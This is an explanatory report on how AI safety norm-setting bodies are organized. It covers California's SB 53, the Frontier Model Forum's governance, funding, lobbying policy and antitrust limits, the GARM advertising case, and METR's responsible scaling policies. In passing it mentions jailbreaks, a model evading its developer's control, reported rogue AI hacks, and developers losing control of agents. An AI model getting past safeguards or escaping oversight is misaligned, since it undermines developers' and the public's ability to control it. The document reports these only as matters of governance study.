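# Organizational Forms for Bodies That Set AI Safety Norms

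## What AI safety norms are and what kinds of body set them

An AI safety norm is a shared rule of conduct for companies that develop artificial intelligence. It may be published advice, a technical standard, a joint promise by several companies, or a law. Many of the newest norms concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that build it, known as frontier developers. Governments, trade associations, charities, standards committees, and mixed groups of companies and researchers all write norms, and the developers themselves have written many.

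Definitions of frontier AI vary. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, usually called SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning (text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law's heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a survey for the World Internet Conference, defines frontier AI by capability, without a fixed threshold, and includes robots and software agents that run on frontier models.

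### What a norm looks like

The capability threshold is a norm that frontier developers largely worked out themselves. A developer names in advance a dangerous capability that a model might develop, tests for it, and commits to extra safeguards if a model reaches the threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this an "if-then commitment". OpenAI's safety framework, for example, rates a model "High" for biology and chemistry if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and the company requires itself to have security controls and safeguards at that level. Words like "severe" are open to interpretation. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) offers a procedure for turning such wording into numerical floors that an auditor could check, but for biological risk the procedure produced no usable number, only a list of the evidence still missing.

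Another common norm is testing before release. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, no later than the release of a new frontier model. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident in which the model does one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. SB 53 does not require the model to pass these assessments. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, found no California law that sets a safety standard a model must meet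 before release.

SB 53 also requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine its behavior), counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not apply to these hacks, which include the OpenAI case.

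### From draft to enforcement

A norm is first drafted, then adopted when a developer accepts it or a legislature or agency imposes it. Someone then has to check whether developers comply and act against those that do not. One body can do all of this, or several can divide the work. For the incident-reporting duty in SB 53, the legislature drafted and adopted the rule, the Office of Emergency Services reviews the reports, and the attorney general can pursue civil penalties, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. For company safety policies, by contrast, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes developers that design their own commitments, choose the evaluation criteria, judge whether they have met them and report on themselves.

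The technical name for the checking stage is conformity assessment. The Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), the White House instruction on how US agencies use private standards, defines it as a direct or indirect demonstration that a product, process or organization fulfills specified requirements. This includes a supplier's own declaration as well as sampling, inspection and certification by an outsider, and the circular doesn't favor any of them. Governments also seem to have done less on checking. Qiao and her co-leads assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using information up to August 31, 2026, and found most of them fairly well prepared in institutions but weaker in evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses. Their study relies on public information, so a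 country that doesn't publish its arrangements would look less prepared than it is.

Norms differ in force as well, and four degrees are worth keeping apart:

- Guidance is published advice. A developer that departs from it faces no formal consequence.
- A voluntary standard is a text that a recognized procedure has produced and that is precise enough to check against. Nobody has to use it, but a company that says it conforms has made a claim that others can test.
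- An officially recognized standard is a text that a government accepts as one way of meeting a legal duty. Usually a company may meet the duty some other way if it can show that it has.
- A binding rule applies whether or not the developer agrees, and a penalty stands behind it.

Non-binding guidance can become enforceable against a company that commits to following it. California's SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the designated document. It counts as complying with the state's reporting duty for as long as it follows the document, and it violates California law if it fails to do so.

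Federal agencies can similarly make voluntary standards binding. Circular A-119 directs them to use voluntary consensus standards instead of their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical, and to report why if they use their own. If an agency incorporates a standard into a regulation by reference, the standard binds everyone the regulation binds. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, relies to an unusual degree on technical standards and codes of practice to turn its broad requirements into concrete obligations, and that industry has a substantial part in shaping both. SB 53 instead requires each large developer to write, publish and comply with its own safety framework, so the company chooses the rules that the statute obliges it to follow.

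### The five forms, and a mixture

A trade association is a nonprofit that the firms in an industry run for their common benefit. In the United States, it is usually tax-exempt under section 501(c)(6) of the tax code, which covers "business leagues". The IRS, the US tax agency, requires a league to improve conditions for one or more whole lines of business. Performing services for individual members is not enough, and a group of businesses that market a single brand does not qualify. The IRS's *Exemption requirements* also requires meaningful support from the league's members. The Frontier Model Forum is a trade association of frontier AI developers.

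A public charity is a nonprofit with a public purpose and broad funding. It is tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3), which covers charitable, scientific and educational purposes as well as "testing for public safety", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*. Private foundations fall under the same section but typically get their money from one family or company. METR, a research group that tests frontier models, is a public charity.

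A standards development organization is defined by its procedure, which is to write technical standards by consensus under published rules. Circular A-119 lists five attributes of this process. It must be open to interested parties and balanced, so that no single interest dominates the decisions. It must give participants due process, including time to review drafts and a fair way of resolving objections. It must also include an impartial appeals process and reach decisions by consensus, which the circular defines as general agreement but not necessarily unanimity.

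A group can call itself a standards organization without having these attributes. Competition Policy International (2019) recounts a lawsuit by NSS, a company that tests security software, against AMTSO, a standards group in the same field. AMTSO invoked a 2004 statute that shields standards organizations from the strictest antitrust rule, under which courts condemn certain agreements among competitors without weighing their effects. In June 2019 the Justice Department intervened, arguing that whether AMTSO qualified for this protection was still a question of fact and that the court should not dismiss the claims under that rule.

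In a multistakeholder body, companies, researchers, civil society groups and sometimes governments draft norms or make decisions together. "Multistakeholder" describes how a body is governed and has no fixed legal meaning.

A statutory body is a public body that legislation creates and gives its powers. According to the Congressional Research Service (2004), public law determines all the actions of US agencies, so an agency cannot take on a job merely because it needs doing. In testimony to a House committee on how to regulate space, Hogue (2017) treated statutes that delegate power to a federal agency as the traditional framework, and also described several frameworks that include private entities.

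The self-regulatory organization is one of these mixed forms. It is a private body funded by its industry, but it writes and enforces binding rules. A government agency approves the rules and hears appeals. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Exploring the Dynamics of Regulatory Adjudication* describes such organizations as both private nonprofits and "governmental deputies". Under the U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, a would-be securities association applies to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which publishes the application and lets interested people comment. The American examples that AI policy writers cite most readily are FINRA in the securities industry and NERC in the electricity grid. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) groups them with hybrids that can pay more than a government does while keeping enforcement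 power and democratic oversight.

On its own, "self-regulation" usually means something much looser. In *Beyond Training* (2026), the term covers the Frontier Model Forum, individual companies' safety policies and the voluntary commitments AI companies made to the White House in 2023, none of which can legally compel anyone.

### Tax status, legal personality and control

The names of these forms mix three things that vary independently. Tax status determines whether a body pays income tax and what it must avoid doing to stay exempt. Legal personality lets it own property, sign contracts and be sued. Control depends on who picks the board and who votes on the text of the norms.

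In the United States, a nonprofit typically gets its legal personality by incorporating under state law, then applies to the IRS for recognition of its tax exemption. Nonprofits with a congressional charter, such as the Girl Scouts, usually incorporate under state law first and ask Congress for the charter afterwards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressionally Chartered Nonprofit Organizations (“Title 36 Corporations”)* (2011). Congress can also create private companies outright, as it did in 1962 with the Communications Satellite Corporation, which had ordinary stockholders. Neither tax status nor corporate form determines who controls an organization. For instance, the ban on private gain in section 501(c)(3) concerns where the money goes, not who sits on the board.

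Multistakeholder bodies show the difference most clearly. One may be a chartered charity with its own directors and bank account, while another may be a drafting process that a regulator convenes and can end, with no legal existence of its own. EU lawmakers provided for a code of practice for general-purpose models in the AI Act partly because formal standardization was poorly suited to the Act's short timetable. A trade association could run a standards committee with all five of the circular's attributes and still be a trade association for tax purposes.

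The 501(c) categories are part of US law. A body with the same members and purposes in Brussels or London would be subject to that country's law on associations, companies and charities, and the 501(c) limits on lobbying would not apply to it.

### Four questions to ask of any such body

In any industry, it is reasonable to ask how far a norm-setting body may lobby, who may join it, who controls its board and money, and what it can do to a company that ignores it. These questions are harder to answer for frontier AI because the firms to be constrained are few and hold most of the expertise. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, starts from this concentration, with companies designing the risk management practices and disclosing the evidence, and government bodies verifying. The pool of people is also small. Of the report's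 contributors, one has since moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI, and one to the California office that receives the incident reports.

Advocacy is any public argument for a policy, while lobbying is an attempt to influence specific legislation. The IRS counts it as lobbying when an organization contacts legislators or their staff, or urges the public to do so, to propose, support or oppose a bill. Federal regulations distinguish direct from grass roots lobbying (eCFR). The IRS definition excludes contact with executive agencies and courts, as well as educational work on policy. A charity that publishes a study of incident reporting is therefore not lobbying, and neither is one that sends the Office of Emergency Services comments on regulations under SB 53. Asking a state senator to vote for SB 53 before it passed would have been lobbying.

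A charity may do some lobbying but risks its exemption if lobbying becomes a substantial part of its activities. A trade association may lobby freely on matters related to its purpose, though it may have to tell members how much of their dues goes to lobbying or else pay a tax on the spending. This matters for AI norms because legislatures decide whether voluntary norms gain legal force. SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions before it passed, and Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that tech industry lobbying had weakened it.

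Membership determines whom a voluntary norm covers. *Beyond Training* points out that a self-regulatory arrangement can bind its members but not a provider that stays out, someone who runs a model on their own machines, or someone who modifies a model whose weights are public. Missing members matter because, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* observes, one company's protections are less effective if its rivals do not adopt comparable ones. Membership also determines who has a say. The American National Standards Institute's historical criterion is that no single interest category should hold more than a third of the seats on a committee for safety-related standards (ANSI, 2021). On a committee of thirty, frontier developers as one category would have at most ten seats, however much more they knew than the other members.

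The question about board and money concerns regulatory capture, which *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023), following Carpenter and Moss, defines as a regulator advancing the interests of the industry or a special interest group instead of the public interest. Capture doesn't require bribery. It can also be cultural, through intellectual or ideological dominance, so a body with clean accounts may still have absorbed the industry's view of the problem. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) attributes the general tendency toward capture to industry groups having more resources than the diffuse public and more at stake in each rule. Rapid innovation, regulators who know less than the firms, and concentrated resources all make capture worse, and all are present in AI. The paper takes this as a warning against hasty legislation. For a private rule-setter, it is useful to check who appoints the directors,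 who funds the staff, and whether the body could lose its directors or funding after an unwelcome decision.

Enforcement ranges from embarrassment to losing the right to do business. Voluntary arrangements rely on reputation, contracts and pressure between companies. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that under developers' own commitments, no institution can make a company modify, delay or withdraw a model. Its example is Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which outside observers regarded as a significant weakening. Anthropic made the revision without consulting government bodies, safety researchers or the people affected. Unlike voluntary commitments, statutes can carry penalties. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the frontier AI laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on transparency, safety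 frameworks and incident reporting. In California, a large developer can face a civil penalty if it publishes no framework or makes a materially false statement about whether it follows its framework.

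## The Frontier Model Forum, a trade association

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on July 26, 2023. According to their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the body would identify best practices, advance safety research and help companies and governments share information about risks. It would also support AI applications for problems such as climate change and cancer, but the Forum no longer lists this aim among its mandates. It now focuses on severe risks to public safety, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

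### Members and the twelve-month test

The Frontier Model Forum announced in May 2024 that Amazon and Meta had joined, and it still had six members in June 2026. Other developers of large models, such as xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, are not members.

The founders first defined a frontier model as one that exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Read literally, that would disqualify a company as soon as a rival released something better. Under the Frontier Model Forum's current definition, a model must outperform all other models that have been in wide deployment for at least 12 months, on either ordinary performance benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities. A model released in December 2026 therefore has to beat everything already in wide use in December 2025, but not a model released in March 2026. The Forum says it drew the definition broadly so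 that more companies could contribute. The standard also rises automatically as newer models reach 12 months of wide deployment, whereas the 10^26-operation threshold in California's SB 53 stays the same until someone changes it.

Under the criteria in the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, a company needs more than technical capability to join. It must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must show that it reviews models for safety throughout their life and that a review can delay or suspend a release. It must also support safety research, including third-party evaluations, and commit to funding the Forum for at least three years. Most of these criteria require a company to have a process, so a company can meet them just as easily if its reviews have never held up a release.

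### Board, budget and staff

The Forum's first annual tax return, republished on the website Siviq, covers July 2023 to June 2024. Each voting member appoints one director. The return lists four of the five voting directors as independent, but on this form that means roughly that the Forum doesn't pay them or do business with them. All four came from the member companies, and the fifth was the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole.

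The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six company representatives on the board, most of them from policy departments and none with a research title. Anthropic's director was its head of global affairs, Google DeepMind's ran frontier policy and public affairs, and OpenAI's was head of national security policy.

No outsider has a seat in the Frontier Model Forum's governance. The founders promised an advisory board with a "diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", and in 2024 the Forum was still promising one that would include academics and civil society. Its current governance description mentions only the executive director and the operating board.

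The members also fund the Forum, which took in $2 million in dues in its first year and spent about $1.03 million. Revenue rose to $3 million the next year. The Forum doesn't publish what each member pays, but both revenue figures would fit dues of $500,000 per company, with four founders paying in the first year and six members in the second. At that rate, the Forum would lose about a sixth of its income if one member left. These sums are small for companies of this size, and any one of them could fund the whole budget.

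Meserole started in October 2023 and made the first hire in March 2024, so the first year's payroll was small, at about $402,000 including benefits. Legal fees came to $202,278, a fifth of all spending. The Forum reported a conflict-of-interest policy but no whistleblower policy, and nobody outside had audited the accounts. Much of that is normal for a new nonprofit, but a whistleblower policy would be useful for a safety body.

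### What it has produced

The Frontier Model Forum mostly produces documents. Its *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports from October 2023 to July 2026. They cover how to test models before release, what a company's safety framework should contain, how to secure model weights, and when a model's biological capabilities call for extra safeguards. A brief from March 2025 sorts the results of biological safety tests into those fit for the public, those only trusted experts should see, and those a company should keep to itself.

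The Forum also funds research through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million pool from the four founding companies and several philanthropies. The fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. One grantee, SecureBio, built the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions that measure how well a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. Another, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts for testing whether models help with bacterial weapons. The Forum took over the fund after the Meridian Institute, the outside nonprofit that had run it, announced in June 2025 that it was closing.

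The output with the least precedent is an agreement to share information. In March 2025 all six members signed it, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out its three categories:

- Vulnerabilities, such as poisoned training data or "jailbreaks", which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards.
- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or to manipulate it.
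- Capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with a biological weapon or to act autonomously in dangerous ways.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from May 2026, states that a company may use the information it receives only for nine listed purposes, all tied to safety and security. This sharing is voluntary and continuous, and it can include near-misses that no law covers. The brief distinguishes it from the incident reporting required by laws like SB 53, which goes one way, to an authority, after a defined event. The Forum argues that companies will share less if doing so can expose them to penalties.

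In its *Progress Update* of February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum said that members had used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and that these had helped them improve their models. It gave no count of exchanges and no example of a company fixing a flaw because another had warned it.

In the best-documented use of the Forum, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to detect "adversarial distillation", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and it becomes adversarial when a competitor does it in breach of the provider's terms. There is a good safety argument for detecting it, because the copy gains the stronger model's capabilities without its safeguards. But the companies would want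 to stop it even if safety were no concern, so their cooperation is weak evidence that they will share information when doing so puts them at a disadvantage.

### Have the members adopted its norms?

The norm that members have most clearly adopted is publishing a safety framework with capability thresholds, which all six have done. But Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and the Forum didn't release its first brief on what a framework should contain until November 2024. All six had also promised frameworks at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and SB 53 now requires them of large developers. The Forum may have shaped the frameworks' content, but it deserves little credit for their existence.

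One could measure the Forum's influence by comparing successive versions of each company's framework with the Forum's reports on thresholds and mitigations. Even a close match would not prove influence, though. The Forum presented its 2025 biosafety threshold as an emerging industry consensus, which suggests it was recording a view its members already held.

Other norms are harder to check from outside. Members signed the information-sharing agreement, but only the participants know how much they use it. Compliance with the security brief depends on internal controls that companies have good reason not to publish. The Forum's list of publications includes no report on whether members follow its guidance. Outsiders have to rely on what companies disclose under state law, what independent evaluators publish, and leaks.

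The Forum has little power over a member that ignores a norm. Its published criteria cover admission and include no procedure for expulsion. Anthropic remained a member after the much-criticized revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Meserole named it among the six members in June 2026. The criteria are loose enough that the revision may well have been compatible with them. The Forum's only real sanction is probably to cut off a member's access to the shared jailbreaks. This would hurt the member somewhat, but antitrust law complicates its use.

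### Lobbying and the tax code

A 501(c)(6) organization may lobby without limit on matters related to its purpose. In a 1961 ruling, the IRS accepted that such lobbying could be a business league's only activity.

Companies normally deduct trade association dues as a business expense, but section 162(e) of the tax code bars them from deducting the share spent on lobbying. Congress extended the ban on lobbying deductions to dues so that companies couldn't avoid it by paying an association to lobby for them. The association must estimate what share of its dues will go to lobbying and notify its members. If it sends no notice, it must pay a "proxy tax" on its lobbying spending at the corporate rate of 21%. Lobbying here includes direct contact with the president, cabinet secretaries and a few other senior officials about their official decisions, which the definition for charities excludes.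 An association that spends $2,000 or less on in-house lobbying, and nothing on outside lobbyists, is exempt from both the notice and the tax.

Suppose an association has six members that each pay $500,000 in dues, and it spends $600,000 of the $3 million, or 20%, on lobbying. If it notifies the members of that share, each can deduct only $400,000. Losing a $100,000 deduction costs a profitable company $21,000, so the six pay $126,000 more in tax. If the association sends no notice, the members deduct their full dues and it owes 21% of $600,000, which is also $126,000. A member with no taxable profit loses nothing that year from a notice, so an association of loss-making companies does better to send one. If the association gives notice of 20% but then spends $900,000 on lobbying, it owes tax on the extra $300,000, or $63,000, unless the IRS lets it add the excess to the next year's estimate.

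So lobbying costs an association about 21 cents extra on the dollar, which is little deterrent. The Forum nevertheless has a policy against lobbying. On its first return it reported no lobbying beyond the $2,000 in-house allowance, and anyone can check the same line in later returns.

The policy probably makes officials more willing to treat the Forum as a source of technical information, and it keeps the members together. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, while trade groups representing other large technology companies opposed it. If the Forum had been required to take a position on the bill, it might have split or, more likely, issued a vague statement.

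On the other hand, legislators hear from each company's lobbyists but not from the one body that pools the companies' safety findings. If a bill sets a badly designed threshold, the Forum can publish a brief on thresholds but can't ask anyone to amend the bill. The board, which consists of the companies' own representatives, can also drop the policy whenever it wants.

The Forum can avoid lobbying and still take part in policy debates. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his June 2026 testimony to a House subcommittee, Meserole (2026) said that he would refrain from advocating specific policy measures. He then recommended that policymakers build on existing information-sharing channels instead of creating new ones, and asked for clearer guidance on antitrust and export controls. This was advocacy, but he named no bill, so it was not lobbying in the tax sense. The Forum has also sent federal agencies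 five sets of written comments. In its May 2026 brief, it argued for narrow definitions of a reportable incident and for deadlines that leave time for analysis, while states were writing incident-reporting rules.

### What competitors may agree on

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute of 1890, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, but courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. Competitors can't avoid the law by acting through a trade association, because courts can treat the association's rules as an agreement among them. A private plaintiff who wins collects three times its damages.

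Courts condemn outright agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition in some market. The defendants can then show a benefit to competition, such as a better product. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the benefit with less harm.

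Courts can treat a group boycott, in which competitors jointly refuse to deal with someone, as illegal per se or judge it under the rule of reason. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a purchasing cooperative that had expelled a member, because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something its members needed to compete. Before expelling a developer from its information-sharing agreement, the Forum would have to consider whether it has that kind of power or control. Today it probably doesn't, but that could change if the shared material became hard to compete without.

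The most important precedent for AI safety is *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978). The society's ethics code barred engineers from competitive bidding, and it argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected that defense because, under the rule of reason, a court asks what an agreement does to competition, and defendants can't argue that competition itself is unsafe. The Court did leave room for ethical norms that regulate competition without suppressing it.

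An agreement among AI developers to delay releases until safeguards improve looks a lot like the engineers' code, because it would restrict output and its main justification would be that racing is dangerous. The legal risk comes from the agreement, so each company may still delay a model on its own and publicly explain why. No court has yet ruled on a safety agreement between AI developers, so the ratings below are inferences from older cases.

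| Joint action by developers | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing test methods and benchmarks | Low | Each company still decides alone what to release, and outsiders can use the methods |
| Sharing jailbreaks and attack reports | Low | The information is technical and need not reveal prices or plans |
| Publishing a danger threshold that each company applies itself | Low to moderate | It standardizes one aspect of quality but restricts nobody's output |
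| Exchanging launch dates or planned capabilities | High | Rivals could use the information to coordinate |
| Jointly cutting off a customer suspected of distillation | High | It is a group boycott, though one company may cut off the customer alone |
| Agreeing to delay releases | High | It restricts output, and courts don't accept safety as an excuse for that |

Technical cooperation can also become an agreement about the pace of development. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the American carmakers and their trade association for conspiring, under a joint research program, to slow the development of pollution controls. The companies settled. The carmakers were accused of delaying safety technology, whereas AI developers would be delaying the product itself, but in both cases competitors would be deciding together how fast to innovate.

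Under the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, competitors may jointly petition the government, even for a law that would restrict competition. Six developers that privately agreed to wait three months before each release would risk an antitrust lawsuit, but they could lawfully ask Congress to impose the same wait. They would have to do so outside the Forum, which has a policy against lobbying.

Formal standards bodies have some statutory antitrust protection that a trade association doesn't get automatically. The Forum relies instead on lawyers and a narrow scope, and says it designed its information-sharing system to comply with antitrust law. The federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, leaving less official guidance. Meserole wrote in a footnote to his testimony that clarity on adversarial distillation would be especially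 valuable.

### The Global Alliance for Responsible Media

The World Federation of Advertisers, a trade association based in Belgium, launched the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in 2019 to help advertisers keep their ads away from harmful online content. Its members defined common categories of such content, including a "brand safety floor" below which a site could lose all advertising.

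Elon Musk's social media company, X, sued the federation and several large advertisers in August 2024. MediaPost's *Musk Appeals Dismissal Of Ad Boycott Suit Against WFA, Others* reported X's allegation that GARM had sparked a massive boycott that cost the company billions in revenue. The federation shut GARM down within days of the lawsuit.

Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (2026) reports that Judge Jane Boyle dismissed X's suit in Dallas on March 26, 2026. She held that X had alleged neither harm to competition nor "antitrust injury", the kind of harm that the antitrust laws exist to prevent, which requires more than losing customers. According to MLex's *X Corp. sees US antitrust claims against advertisers dismissed* (2026), she also considered whether the alleged boycott was meant to benefit rival platforms, and found that X had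 not shown that the boycott let those platforms corner the market. A court in the same federal district dismissed a similar suit by the video platform Rumble, partly because it lacked jurisdiction over the defendants, according to JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company’s antitrust lawsuit*.

X appealed to the Fifth Circuit, where lawyers were still filing briefs in August 2026. The American Antitrust Institute supports neither side but wants the court to separate the question of injury from the question of whether anyone broke the law (*AAI Urges Fifth Circuit to Clarify Antitrust Injury Doctrine*). Yun (2026) supports X in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*. He argues that when members of a trade association bargain jointly with a trading partner, they harm that partner directly, so it can sue even if it doesn't compete with any of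 them. If the court agrees, AI developers would face a greater risk of lawsuits from customers or suppliers that they jointly turn away.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, has had more success than X. In April 2026 it settled with three of the largest advertising agencies, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu. Its complaint alleged that the three had used GARM and a second trade group to establish common brand-safety standards (quoted in MediaPost's *FTC*, 2026). They neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing (Campaign Asia, *FTC settles alleged boycott and ‘unlawful collusion’ between WPP, Publicis and Dentsu*). They agreed not to join or enforce any agreement that restricts agencies' business with a publisher because of its news or political content (summarized in MLex's *Three ad agencies settle with US FTC, states over alleged group boycott*, 2026).

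The FTC says a fourth agency, Havas, has since agreed to a similar proposed order. It also has final orders with the first three agencies and with Omnicom/IPG. The wider investigation covered more than a dozen media and advertising groups, including the World Federation of Advertisers, according to Claims Journal's *FTC Close to Settlements in Ad Boycott Probe, Lawyer Says* (2026).

GARM is only a partial comparison for the Forum. GARM's categories affected which sites received advertising, and the dispute was about political speech, whereas a shared method for testing whether a model can help make a pathogen excludes nobody from business. But the FTC objected to the common standards themselves as collusion, and developers that agree on minimum safety requirements are also setting a common standard. The FTC settled, so no court has tested its theory. GARM closed long before a judge found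 the case against it inadequate, and the Forum, with $3 million a year, would struggle to pay for a defense on that scale.

### Should companies write their own norms?

The main argument for a trade association is its members' knowledge. Developers see their models months before anyone else does, and they employ the people who know which safeguards fail. They are also more likely to show a jailbreak to a peer under a confidentiality agreement than to a regulator that could fine them. A trade association can act quickly. The Forum published its first brief three months after its founding, and it can replace a brief without waiting for a legislature. Rules that companies help write may be more practical for engineers to follow.

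However, the Forum's members have a conflict of interest, because they help to set danger thresholds and a strict threshold can delay their revenue. This matters even if every member acts in good faith. If the Forum publishes what all six members can accept, its guidance will tend to be close to the practice of the least willing member, and calling it an industry consensus can make that level look sufficient. The members also choose which topics to leave out. In its founding announcement, the Forum referred to a wide range of potential risks, but it now concentrates on mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks, which are serious but are also the risks on which companies and governments disagree least.

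At the June 2026 hearing, Rep. Delia Ramirez, the senior Democrat, objected to voluntary norms in principle. She called for statutory rules with real consequences instead, and said that companies should have to prove their systems safe before release (Hendrix 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). The Forum's defenders can reply that a legislature still needs someone to work out what "safe" means for a given test, and that published methods help with that even if the companies had mixed motives for writing them. This reply supports the Forum's work on measurement, where competitors can freely agree on methods, but it doesn't extend to restraint, because they can't safely agree to hold a model back.

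One compromise is for the Forum to hand the drafting of standards to a body with wider participation. In his testimony, Meserole cited a project at INCITS, a US standards committee for information technology, to write a standard for managing risks unique to frontier AI, and said that the Forum contributes to standards efforts. Others would go further and make the Forum a regulator under government supervision.

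Some of the Forum's founders seem to want a stronger body as well. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) recounts a September report that the three companies plan a separate body, without government oversight, to set standards for testing, incident reporting and outside auditors. They had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Bill Gates said that month that self-regulation is not enough for AI. Without an agency overseeing it, the new body would face the same antitrust limits as the Forum, and would reach those limits sooner if it tried to punish a company for releasing a model.

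## METR, a public charity

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a US nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models and publishes the results. It began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, and announced its independence in December 2023. METR studies AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It is funded mostly by donations and accepts no money from AI companies, whereas the Frontier Model Forum's members fund the Forum and fill its board. METR has done more than the Forum to establish the norm that developers publish safety frameworks with capability thresholds.

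### From a proposal to twelve policies

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published while the group was still called ARC Evals, proposed that each developer state what level of AI capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue. A good policy would have five parts. The developer names the capabilities that would make further scaling unsafe (limits) and the safeguards it needs (protections). It explains how it will catch warning signs early (evaluation), says whether it will pause if the safeguards can't keep up (response), and lets outsiders check that it is following the policy (accountability).

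Suppose a model could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. Its developer would have to prevent users from getting this help and anyone from stealing the weights. If the developer couldn't prevent misuse, it could not deploy the model, even internally. If it couldn't prevent theft, it would have to stop developing further models with that capability until its security improved.

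METR hoped that the idea would appeal to people who disagreed about how dangerous AI is. Those who wanted a moratorium would get a pause if tests found a dangerous capability, and those who thought the worry premature could expect the tests to find nothing. This requires tests that catch real dangers without constant false alarms, and METR acknowledged that it might be impossible to build them. It also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. A month later it reworded the post because some readers feared that it was presenting such policies as a good substitute for regulation.

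Anthropic published the first company policy on September 19, 2023, a week before METR's post. It credited ARC Evals with originating the framework that inspired its own. Anthropic (2026) later said that its policy had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar ones.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, which the UK and South Korea hosted, 16 companies then jointly agreed to publish safety frameworks. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists signatories from Europe, the Middle East and Asia as well as the large American developers. The UK government has since added names to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more companies had joined by December 2025.

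By then, twelve companies had published a policy. IBM, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai had all signed in Seoul but were not among them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve and counts how many contain each of nine elements:

| Element | Policies that include it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | None |
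| Accountability measures | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
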